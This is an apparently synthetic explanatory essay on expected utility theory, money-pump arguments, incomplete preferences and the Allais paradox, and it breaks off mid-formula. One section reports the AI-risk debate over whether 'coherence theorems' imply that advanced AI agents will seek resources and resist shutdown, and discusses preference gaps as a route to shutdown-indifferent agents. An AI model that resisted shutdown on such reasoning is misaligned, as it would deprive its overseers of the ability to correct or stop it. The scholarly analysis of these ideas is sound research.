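# Utility functions as a foundation for rational agency, and the argument from procrastination paradoxes

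## What utility functions are and what expected utility theory claims

A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent facing uncertainty ranks its options by the probability-weighted average of these numbers and chooses one with the highest average. Frank Ramsey sketched the modern version in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it axioms in 1944, and Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to choices where the agent is not given the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals, calls it "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", meaning the rationality of choosing means to one's ends. Critics object to how it handles infinite value, goods that are difficult or impossible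 to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

### Preferences, outcomes and lotteries

Expected utility theory starts from preferences, which are comparisons between two options. Some economists take a preference to be just a disposition to choose one thing over another. Most philosophers take it to be a judgement that one thing is better or more worth choosing, which explains the choice. On either view, utility measures preference and need not correspond to money, pleasure or self-interest. For example, a parent who would die to save a child has a higher utility for the outcome in which the child lives.

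An example from the encyclopedia's companion entry on expected utility, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, shows how the averaging works. A walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Carrying the umbrella guarantees 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should carry it. In general, if an option leads to outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is

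EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but carrying the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the theory would now recommend leaving it. The theory therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities being meaningful, as well as their order. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" denied that these sizes mean anything. They argued that a person who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals a ranking, and that any three numbers in the right order fit it equally well.

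An agent's choices among lotteries reveal how much it prefers one thing to another, because they show what risks it will take to get the one it prefers. A lottery, in this literature, is an option that yields each of several prizes with a known probability. pA + (1−p)B stands for the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

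A ≽ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result assumes that these preferences meet four conditions.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | For all A and B: A ≽ B or B ≽ A. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. |
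| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a p between 0 and 1 (inclusive) with pA + (1−p)C ~ B. |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, leaves their order as it was. | For all C and all p with 0 < p ≤ 1: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. |

Expected utility theory also makes the technical assumption that an agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery that gives the same prizes with the same overall probabilities.

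Completeness and transitivity together put every lottery in one ranking, with ties allowed. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires such a ranking. A common defence of transitivity is that an agent without it will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Continuity seems odd at first because it implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for $10, which many people would deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) argues in reply that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the tiny risk of death.

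Independence rests on the idea that whatever two lotteries have in common gives no reason to prefer either. Many people violate it in a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised, and most rival theories drop or weaken it. The "only if" half of the axiom is not enough to guarantee that utilities can represent an agent's preferences. Consider an agent for whom any positive chance of a prize is as good as the prize itself and better than no chance at all. Mixing two lotteries with a third can turn this agent's strict preference between them into a tie but never reverses it, so the agent satisfies the "only if" half. Yet no utilities fit the agent's preferences, because a half chance of the prize would have to be valued halfway between the prize and nothing, and this agent values it as much as the prize.

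The theorem is as follows. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for any lotteries A and B,

A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

Decision theorists call a result of this kind a representation theorem. The function u is unique apart from its scale and zero point, so any other function v that represents the same preferences has the form v = a·u + b, with a greater than zero. *Preference*, a chapter of Schwarz's lecture notes on decision theory, develops the usual comparison with temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so calling the second temperature twice the first is meaningless. Ratios between temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. The rise from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the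 rise from 10 to 20, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Similarly, an outcome has no utility in isolation, and the theorem provides no way to compare one person's utilities with another's.

The encyclopedia's decision theory entry also gives an example of how to calculate a utility. An agent choosing a holiday likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, with Bangkok in between. Since the scale and zero point are free, we can set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. We then offer the agent a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with probability p of Cardiff and 1−p of Amsterdam, and adjust p until the agent is indifferent. If this happens at p = 3/4, the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. Because the agent values Bangkok and the lottery equally, u(Bangkok) = 3/4. If we had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would have been 4. These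 values are the same utility function rescaled by v = 4u + 1.

The number also determines preferences the agent hasn't yet been asked about. This agent must prefer Bangkok to a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, which is worth 1/2, and a lottery with a 4/5 chance of Cardiff to Bangkok. Any other preferences here would violate one of the axioms.

The proof repeats this measurement for every outcome. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, for each outcome in between there is a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent finds equally good, and the chance of the best in that gamble is the outcome's utility. By independence, we can replace each prize in any lottery with its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. Multiplying out the chances reduces the lottery to one gamble between the best outcome and the worst, in which the chance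 of the best is p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ). The agent prefers a larger chance of the best, so it ranks lotteries by that sum, which is their expected utility.

Using expected utility to measure the utilities that the theory then averages seems circular. *Preference* answers that measuring any hidden quantity requires an assumption about how it relates to things we can observe, and that this procedure can fail. An agent might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok but prefer Bangkok to every gamble with any chance of Amsterdam. No utility for Bangkok would fit those preferences, so the axioms rule out some preferences an agent could have.

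People seldom know the probabilities of the outcomes they face. Savage's approach derives probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences. He replaces lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world, such as rain or no rain. If an agent would rather stake a prize on rain than stake the same prize on snow, Savage takes the agent to consider rain more likely than snow. He proves that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, exactly one probability function fits the agent's comparisons of likelihood. This function, together with a utility function unique up to scale and zero point, represents the agent as maximising expected utility. The theory requires the agent to have preferences about every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an "act" that results in a miserable wet stroll when it does not rain. It also requires events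 of arbitrarily small probability. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker later built a theory without such artificial acts, though its probabilities are less definite.

### Three claims that go by the name of a foundation

People who call utility functions the foundation of rational agency may be making any of three claims. The *representation claim* is that a utility function can represent coherent preferences. The *maximisation claim* is that a rational agent must choose an option with the highest expected utility. The *computation claim* is that a rational agent contains a function from possible worlds to numbers and computes it when deciding what to do.

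Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem proves the representation claim, where "coherent" means satisfying the four axioms. To reach a conclusion about how agents ought to be, one must also argue, for each axiom, that reason requires it.

The theorem does not support the computation claim, because many different inner workings can produce the same preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, though it is not one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and values but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in peril, and he values her peril highly, yet he still prefers the course that keeps her safe.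 The theorem assigns Holmes the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, but they no longer describe his beliefs and values. Meacham and Weisberg note that ruling out such a mind requires a psychological assumption that the theorem does not contain.

Inferring that an agent really is a maximiser from the fact that it can be represented as one requires a further premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Reality Condition. Some theorists would make this premise true by definition. Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contrasts constructivists, for whom the structure of an agent's preferences explains the numbers, with realists, for whom the numbers stand for psychological states that help to cause the preferences. A constructivist can grant that every agent who satisfies the axioms has a utility function, but only because, on this view,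 having one just means having those preferences. Even on the realist view, an agent can have strengths of desire without working out a number for each possible world.

The maximisation claim is closer to the theorem but still goes beyond it. For an agent who satisfies the axioms, an option maximises expected utility exactly when the agent prefers no other available option to it. But the axioms only constrain how the agent ranks options, so they do not by themselves require the agent to choose one ranked highest. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, treats the requirement to maximise as separate from the requirement to have transitive and complete preferences, and argues that both apply only to agents who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts.

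An older argument for maximising expected utility does not rely on the axioms. If an agent takes the same gamble many times in independent trials, then by the law of large numbers, the average gain per trial will almost certainly be close to the gamble's expected utility. Over a long run, gambles with higher expected utility therefore almost surely yield more utility. The argument applies well to repeated bets such as roulette, but it gives little support for maximising in choices people make a few times at most, such as choosing a career or a spouse.

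The other gap is that the axioms do not ensure that any available option has maximal expected utility. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) describes an agent who may name any natural number n and will receive n dollars. If the agent values each dollar equally, naming a larger number is always better, so no choice is best. The same problem can arise when utility is bounded. If the holiday-maker can choose any lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam in which the chance of Cardiff is less than 1, there are only two outcomes, no utility is above 1, and the agent satisfies all four axioms. But for every lottery the agent could pick, another is better because it gives a higher chance of Cardiff.

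### Policies, maxima and suprema

In simpler problems, the maximum and the supremum of a set of values are the same. The maximum is the highest value that some option reaches. The supremum is the smallest number that no value exceeds, whether or not any option reaches it. The set of all numbers below 1 has no maximum, because for any number x in the set, the number halfway between x and 1 is larger and still below 1. Its supremum is 1, because any smaller number has members of the set above it. Adding 1 to the set gives it a maximum, which equals the supremum. The dollar amounts in Meacham's case have neither a maximum nor a supremum, because they have no finite upper limit.

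A policy is a complete plan that specifies what the agent does at every point where it may have to choose. "Carry the umbrella if the sky is grey at breakfast, otherwise leave it" is a small policy. Meacham's equivalent notion, a comprehensive strategy, is a function that maps each decision problem (the agent's current degrees of belief, utilities and available acts) to one of the available acts. Like a single act, a policy has an expected utility, which is the average utility of what may happen if the agent follows it. A set of policies may likewise have a supremum that none of them attains.

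Suppose an agent can press a button once, on any day it likes. The reward has utility 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third, and so on towards 1. On every day, pressing the button tomorrow is better than pressing it today, but an agent that always waits never presses it and gets nothing.

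## Must a rational agent rank all its options consistently?

The agent with the button runs into trouble even though a utility function represents its preferences. Most arguments about the axioms of expected utility theory concern the opposite case, an agent whose preferences violate an axiom, so no utility function represents them. The best-known argument that such preferences are irrational is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent's preferences allow but that leaves it worse off. Money pumps are a good argument against circular preferences. The argument against an agent that has no preference between some of its options is much weaker, and the arguments for the other axioms depend on it.

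### The money pump

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* finds the idea in Ramsey's 1926 work and credits its development to Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes in 1955. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book that defends all four axioms by this method, opens with an academic choosing among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank outweighs a $500 difference in pay. But they prefer C to A, because the higher rank does not outweigh a $1,000 difference.

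The candidate starts with contract A. The dean offers to swap A for C for a $20 fee, then C for B for another $20, and then B for A for another $20. The candidate accepts each time because they prefer the new contract, even after paying the fee. They end up with A again and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the offers.

To conclude that the candidate's preferences are irrational, we need four premises:

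1. An agent that prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so there is some small fee it would pay to get the better thing. Without this premise, the candidate could escape by refusing ever to pay.
2. An agent accepts any swap to something it prefers.
3. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
4. If certain preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

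The fourth premise is a reply to the objection that hardly anyone meets such a dean. Gustafsson holds that whether an agent is rational cannot depend on which offers it happens to get.

Thoma questions what makes the loss irrational. Decision theorists usually judge an agent's choices by its preferences among whole outcomes. Thoma argues that the money-pump argument fails by that standard and works only if we judge the candidate by more basic desires, such as the desire for money. But the candidate could also satisfy those desires by ignoring a preference at a crucial moment, or changing it for a while, and otherwise keep the cycle. Only the wish for stable choice dispositions, which Thoma also uses to justify the requirement to maximise, gives a reason to drop the cycle altogether.

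### Agents that see the trades coming

The second premise describes an agent that judges each trade in isolation. If the dean reveals the offers one at a time, the candidate's loss proves little, since anyone can lose money to someone who knows more. The candidate therefore has to know all three offers from the start. The usual objection is that they would then refuse the first trade, because they can see that it leads back to contract A and leaves them $60 poorer.

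Backward induction offers a slightly different way out of the pump. An agent using it predicts its last choice first and works back to the present. At the third offer, the candidate would swap B for A. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending with A and $60 less, while refusing it means keeping C at a total cost of $20. The candidate prefers the latter, so they would refuse the second offer. Knowing this, they accept the first, because C is worth $20 to them. The pump stops after that one trade, and the candidate has paid only for something they wanted.

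Around 2000, Wlodek Rabinowicz found a pump that works on agents who reason this way. The dean makes at most three offers but repeats any offer that the candidate refuses. Suppose the candidate has taken the first swap and holds C. If they refuse the swap to B, the dean will offer it again and they will take it, ending with B. If they accept it now, they will go on to pay for A. They prefer A with less money to B, so they accept. By similar reasoning, refusing the first swap would also have left them with B. They therefore accept that swap too, and end up back with A and less money.

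This argument requires the candidate to trust their own later rationality even after an irrational choice. If they expect that after taking the first swap they would blunder and end with C, they should refuse the swap, because B is better than C. A candidate who believes they are rational can still expect this, because the blunders would come only after a choice that is itself irrational.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids the problem with a pump in which every choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealings. In the version Gustafsson gives in the book, the dean asks for money upfront. The dean first offers to take $20 and go away, leaving the candidate with A. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B for free. If the candidate refuses again, the dean finally offers to swap A for C for free.

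The candidate would take C at the final offer, so the offer before it is a choice between B and C, and they would take B. At the start, they are therefore choosing between B and A with $20 less. They prefer A with $20 less, so they pay $20 for A, the contract they already had.

The proof does not assume that the candidate would still trust their own rationality after making an irrational choice. Suppose the candidate can reach the final offer without choosing irrationally. They would then still trust themselves and expect to take C, so it was irrational to refuse B earlier, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning, applied one step earlier, shows that it is irrational to refuse the dean's opening demand. A longer series of offers can raise the payment above $1 million, if the candidate's preferences stay the same when they have slightly more or less money.

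The candidate might try to avoid the charge of inconsistency by describing the outcomes more finely. Perhaps they prefer A with $20 less to B, but prefer B to "A with $20 less when I could have kept A for free". Gustafsson replies that, without limits on such descriptions, any series of choices would count as consistent. Outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and the lost chance of keeping A is by then a sunk cost. This reply assumes that only the options still open should matter to a choice. Those who defend sticking to a plan against one's later preferences deny this. Gustafsson also rejects the claim that money-pump arguments are invalid because infinite series of offers would exploit even impeccable agents.

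So far the argument excludes only circles of strict preference, but the transitivity axiom also applies to ties. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste might be unable to tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but able to tell one from three and prefer three. The drinker is then indifferent between one and two and between two and three. These preferences break the axiom without forming such a circle.

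Small prices turn the drinker's attitudes into a cycle of strict preferences, which the dean can exploit. If two lumps cost a cent and three lumps cost two cents, the drinker prefers three lumps at two cents to one free lump, because the difference in taste is worth the price. They also prefer one free lump to two lumps at a cent, and two lumps at a cent to three at two cents, because in each case they can't taste the difference and the first option is cheaper. This derivation assumes that a cent is enough to break a tie. If it isn't, the drinker's attitude is less like indifference and more like an inability to compare, and the defender of transitivity must rely instead on the argument for completeness.

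### Options that an agent cannot compare

Robert Aumann called the completeness axiom "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, as quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the doubt with Kay, for whom neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month course in oil painting is better than the other. If she were indifferent between them, a seventh day at the beach would make the holiday better than the course. But for Kay, seven days are better than six and still no better than the course.

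Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls Kay's attitude a preferential gap and uses the extra day to test for it. Someone who is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it is improved, however slightly, whereas someone with a preferential gap will still have no preference after at least some improvements. Kay's choices alone may not reveal which attitude she has, because if she is forced to choose she will pick something, perhaps at random, even if she is not indifferent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) identifies a similar problem in the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. People comparing two alternatives generally have to state a preference, so the data cannot record that they found the two incomparable.

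An agent can satisfy completeness without having considered every pair of options. Gustafsson compares the agent to a calculator, which stores no list of sums but can work out any sum on request. Kay violates the axiom only if, after comparing the two options, she would still neither rank one above the other nor consider them equal.

Kay has booked the seven-day holiday (A+). Someone offers to swap it for the course (B), and since she does not prefer A+ to B, she may accept. The same person then offers to swap B for the six-day holiday (A). She does not prefer B to A either, so she may accept again. If she accepts both swaps, she loses a day at the beach and gains nothing in return.

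John Broome's version of the story of Abraham has the same structure. Abraham cannot weigh obedience to God against his son Isaac's life, so he may reasonably set out to sacrifice Isaac. At the foot of the mountain he still cannot weigh them, so he may reasonably turn back. But turning back there is worse than never having set out, because the journey has badly damaged the trust between father and son.

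Kay's preferences allow her loss but don't force it. The candidate with circular preferences prefers to accept at each step, and could avoid losing only by acting against a preference. Kay could refuse the second offer and keep the course without acting against any preference. She would then have swapped A+ for something she considers no worse, and the exploiter would have no guaranteed gain.

Gustafsson accepts that this is a poor pump and constructs one that does force the loss. He adds a principle of precaution, under which an agent should not give up an option if doing so might lead it, through choices that are each permissible, to something worse and cannot lead it to anything better. With this principle, Kay would refuse the first of the two swaps above and so avoid the loss.

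But the same caution makes Kay lose a day in a longer series. Suppose her gap is wide enough to include a five-day holiday and a slightly shortened course. She holds the seven-day holiday and gets up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series.

| Offer | She may swap seven days at the beach for | Why she would accept or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six days | Refusing might leave her with five days and cannot lead to anything she prefers to six, so she accepts. |
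| 2 | Five days | Refusing leads to the full course, which she cannot compare with five days, so she might do either. |
| 3 | The full course | Refusing might leave her with the shortened course and cannot lead to anything she prefers to the full one, so she would accept. |
| 4 | The shortened course | She cannot compare it with seven days, so she might do either. |

The table shows the backward induction when read from bottom to top. Kay takes six days at the first offer, although she could have kept seven by refusing every offer.

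### A rule against going backwards

Thornley proposes a rule that defeats both pumps: never choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. In the two-swap case, Kay may give up seven days for the course, but she will not then take six days. In the longer series, she can refuse the first three offers. At the fourth, she keeps her seven days, because the shortened course is worse than the full course she has just refused. She can therefore decline the six-day holiday at the start without risking ending up with the shortened course.

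The rule never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can reason backwards. Suppose it did. She has given up X and must now choose between Y and Z. She prefers Y to Z, but Y is worse than X, so the rule requires her to take Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both options were therefore worse than X, and she would have foreseen this and kept X.

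Gustafsson thinks a rule like this gives weight to a sunk cost. Once Kay has swapped her holiday for the course, she can no longer have seven days at the beach, and only her comparison of the remaining options should guide her. If she prefers neither, it is hard to see why taking either would be irrational.

That is a good objection to the claim that reason requires Kay to follow the rule. But Thornley needs to claim only that she can follow it without acting against any preference. An agent that follows the rule avoids the loss, whether or not breaking it would have been irrational. Gustafsson's longer pump forces a loss only on an agent that ignores what it has turned down. The pump for circular preferences also assumes that the agent ignores this, but the assumption is easier to defend there, because a candidate who escaped by keeping to an earlier plan would have to choose a contract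 they like less at the moment of choice.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results for a related rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans that its preferences currently allow and picks any that was not strictly worse than another such plan earlier on. An agent that combines this rule with backward induction will neither accept a sure loss nor pass up a sure gain, even when chance events affect what happens. Its preferences need not be fully transitive, as long as no circle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. Petersen also shows that backward induction with a similar rule that lacks the look-back condition does not guarantee this protection.

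### Many utility functions instead of one

No single utility function fits Kay. If the course had the same number as both holidays, the two holidays would have to have the same number as each other, but she prefers seven days to six. A set of utility functions can represent her. She considers one option at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility:

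A ≽ B exactly when EUᵤ(A) ≥ EUᵤ(B) for every u in the set.

Suppose Kay's set contains two utility functions. Both give a seven-day holiday 7 and a six-day holiday 6, but one gives the course 10 and the other gives it 3. Both functions rank seven days above six, but one ranks the course above both holidays and the other ranks it below them, so Kay has a gap between the course and either holiday. She can still compare some gambles that include the course. A coin toss between the course and seven days has an expected utility of 8.5 on one function and 5 on the other, while a coin toss between the course and six days has 8 and 4.5. The first toss has the higher expected utility on both functions, so Kay prefers it, although she cannot compare its two prizes.

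We can also think of the set as containing every way of filling in Kay's gaps. She might rank the course above both holidays, level with seven days, between the two, level with six days, or below both. Petersen lists the same five rankings for another case in which an agent cannot compare one option to two others. With gambles, each ranking allows many sizes for the differences between utilities, so the full set can be very large. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* proves a representation theorem of this kind in which the family of functions is in general uncountable.

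### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI risk turned the money pump from an argument about rationality into a prediction about advanced AI. Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that a system must maximise expected utility to avoid wasting its resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later wrote that a family of "coherence theorems" supports this conclusion. The argument was that advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They will therefore behave as expected utility maximisers, and such agents, according to the argument, are likely to seek resources and resist shutdown.

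Thornley reviewed the theorems that these authors cite and found none that shows agents must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with incoherent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they place no constraint on preferences. Cox's theorem is also about belief alone. The complete class theorem does show that a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every circumstance a positive chance, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

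One critic answered in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose an agent assigns to every pair of possible worlds the amount it would pay to move from one to the other, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, then it would move from the third back to the first only if paid. Otherwise the three moves would form a money pump. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it excludes only cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move.

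The critic then agreed that no coherence theorems exist in Thornley's sense, but thought that sense too narrow, because people seldom list all of a theorem's assumptions when they summarise it in English. Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* preferred Yudkowsky's looser usage, in which a coherence theorem is any result linking the avoidance of some self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) uses the term for a result about a world where each state and action determine the next state, and values are attached to the state at some final time. Much of this disagreement is about how to use the term. Thornley is right that the cited theorems assume completeness rather than derive it, which is the point that matters for the prediction.

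Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, tried to supply the missing derivation. They model an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. In their example, John and David share a pizza and may get chances to swap it for another. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is David's favourite of the three and John's least favourite. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom when two swaps would have got them pepperoni.

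Before trading begins, John and David can sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with a chosen probability. If they choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, the only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with gaps in its preferences has the same incentive to fill them, and will end up with a utility function.

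Thornley replied that the veto causes the loss, not the gaps. An agent that looks ahead can accept anchovy because it foresees getting pepperoni, so it gains the benefit of the contract without completing its preferences. An agent that does not look ahead never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth answered that an agent can plan for the future without knowing which trades it will meet, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the real world. Thornley responded by treating an uncertain later trade as part of a lottery. Suppose an agent holding anchovy has a 50 per cent chance of being able to swap it for pepperoni, and would then do so with probability p. Choosing anchovy therefore gives the agent a 0.5p chance of pepperoni, and anchovy otherwise. Whether the agent prefers this lottery, prefers mushroom, or has no preference between them, it can choose without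 following a dominated strategy.

Commitment does not always help an agent that cannot look ahead, either. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. In half of cases, choosing B would lead to an improved A later, and in the other half, choosing A would lead to an improved B. The agent's chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Committing to A or B changes this chance only if one kind of opportunity is more common. The contract argument therefore applies best when a designer or training process sets a short-sighted agent's preferences using rough information about the trades the agent will face. It does not show that an agent that can plan must have complete preferences.

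Wentworth objected that preference gaps may not last, because an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that picking B over an improved A once does not reveal a preference for B, because the agent might pick the improved A next time. Petersen argues that the gaps do not close when the agent knows what choices it may face. Some may close when unforeseen options turn up, but Petersen proves a permanent limit on how many.

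Thornley wants such gaps to last because an agent with no preference about when it shuts down might have no reason to resist or seek shutdown. But Thornley concedes that the agent may not mind having the gaps filled, which is a serious limitation. An agent usually has reason to protect its preferences, because losing them would lead it to make choices it now considers worse. Filling a gap would not lead to such choices.

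### What is left without completeness

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the form of independence that the representation theorem needs all take completeness as a premise. Continuity would be doubtful even if completeness were granted. Suppose someone, as in the $10 example, will accept no risk of death for a small gain. An exploiter could charge this person a fixed fee to remove an arbitrarily small risk of death. This is almost a money pump, but the person does get a lower risk of death in return. Gustafsson allows that a ban on such payments may be less plausible than a ban on paying for what one could have kept for free.

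The argument against circles of strict preference rests on the four premises about the dean, with backward induction in place of short-sighted trading, and on the assumption that only options still open should matter. It does not require completeness. Gustafsson extends it to circles that include some ties by also assuming that making one of two equally good options slightly worse breaks the tie. Thornley's proof that the look-back rule is harmless requires more than this, namely that strict preferences are transitive. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents it, Thornley's 2024 argument that many agents would act to prevent their own shutdown also assumes transitivity, along with backward induction.

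Petersen's results require only the absence of such circles. This is also exactly the condition under which the gaps in an agent's preferences can be filled in to give a complete and transitive ranking, usually in more than one way. Money pumps therefore give good reason to think that a rational agent's preferences agree with at least one consistent ranking of its options. To conclude that they amount to a single ranking, we must also assume that a rational agent ignores what it has already turned down.

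## Risk and the independence axiom

An agent can rank all its options in one consistent order without ranking gambles by their average utility. It might rank them by their worst outcome, or accept a lower average in return for less spread. The independence axiom rules this out by requiring that mixing the same third lottery into two others does not change their order. Thoma gives the example of someone who prefers a game with a 10 per cent chance of winning a pitcher of beer to a game with a 20 per cent chance of winning a pint. If this person learns that they may not get to play tonight, they should still prefer the game with the pitcher.

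The independence axiom makes a lottery's value the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities because it fixes how much each shift in probability matters. In expected utility theory, moving one percentage point of probability from one prize to another changes the lottery's value by 0.01 times the difference between the two prizes' utilities, whatever else the lottery contains. Without independence, the same shift could matter a lot in one lottery and hardly at all in another. The agent could still give every lottery a score, but the score need not be an average of this kind.

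### Allais's two choices

In 1953 Allais published a pair of choices in which many people treat the same move differently. The prizes depend on which of 100 tickets comes up.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

The first choice is between A, which is $1 million for certain, and B, which gives an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between C, an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and D, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people choose A and then D.

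No utility function fits both choices. If an expected utility maximiser prefers A to B, then

u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

If it prefers D to C, then

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($0) gives

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m),

which contradicts the earlier result. It doesn't help to suppose that the fifth million is worth much less than the first, because the derivation assumes nothing about the shape of u.

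Savage himself first preferred A and D, then decided this was a mistake. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, quotes the comparison Savage used to explain why. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which brings the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. The comparison works if the other 89 tickets are as irrelevant as the price of the car. But A offers a guarantee that C does not, and Savage's critics think it can be reasonable to care about that.

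Another response is to describe the outcomes more finely. Ending up with nothing may be worse after turning down a certain million than after a long shot, because of the disappointment. If so, B and D have different worst outcomes and the contradiction disappears. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves more generally that an agent that cares about what would have happened under the alternatives can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, if each outcome includes that information. Earlier critics had said that such preferences violate the axioms.

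As with circular preferences, describing the outcomes more finely makes the agent consistent by making the axioms less demanding. It also doesn't work in every case. Thoma points out that we can imagine an agent that wants only money, feels no disappointment and still chooses A and D. Expected utility theory implies that this agent is irrational, and it is not obvious why.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

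The philosopher Lara Buchak accepts the Allais choices and changes expected utility theory instead. In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2012), she objects that the theory does not let an agent care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its minimum. Her alternative uses the agent's attitude to risk as well as utilities and probabilities.

To see how it works, list a gamble's possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, …, uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. We can then write expected utility as the worst utility plus a series of possible improvements, each multiplied by the chance of getting at least that far:

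EU = u₁ + P₂(u₂ − u₁) + P₃(u₃ − u₂) + … + Pₙ(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Buchak's formula applies a function r to each of these chances:

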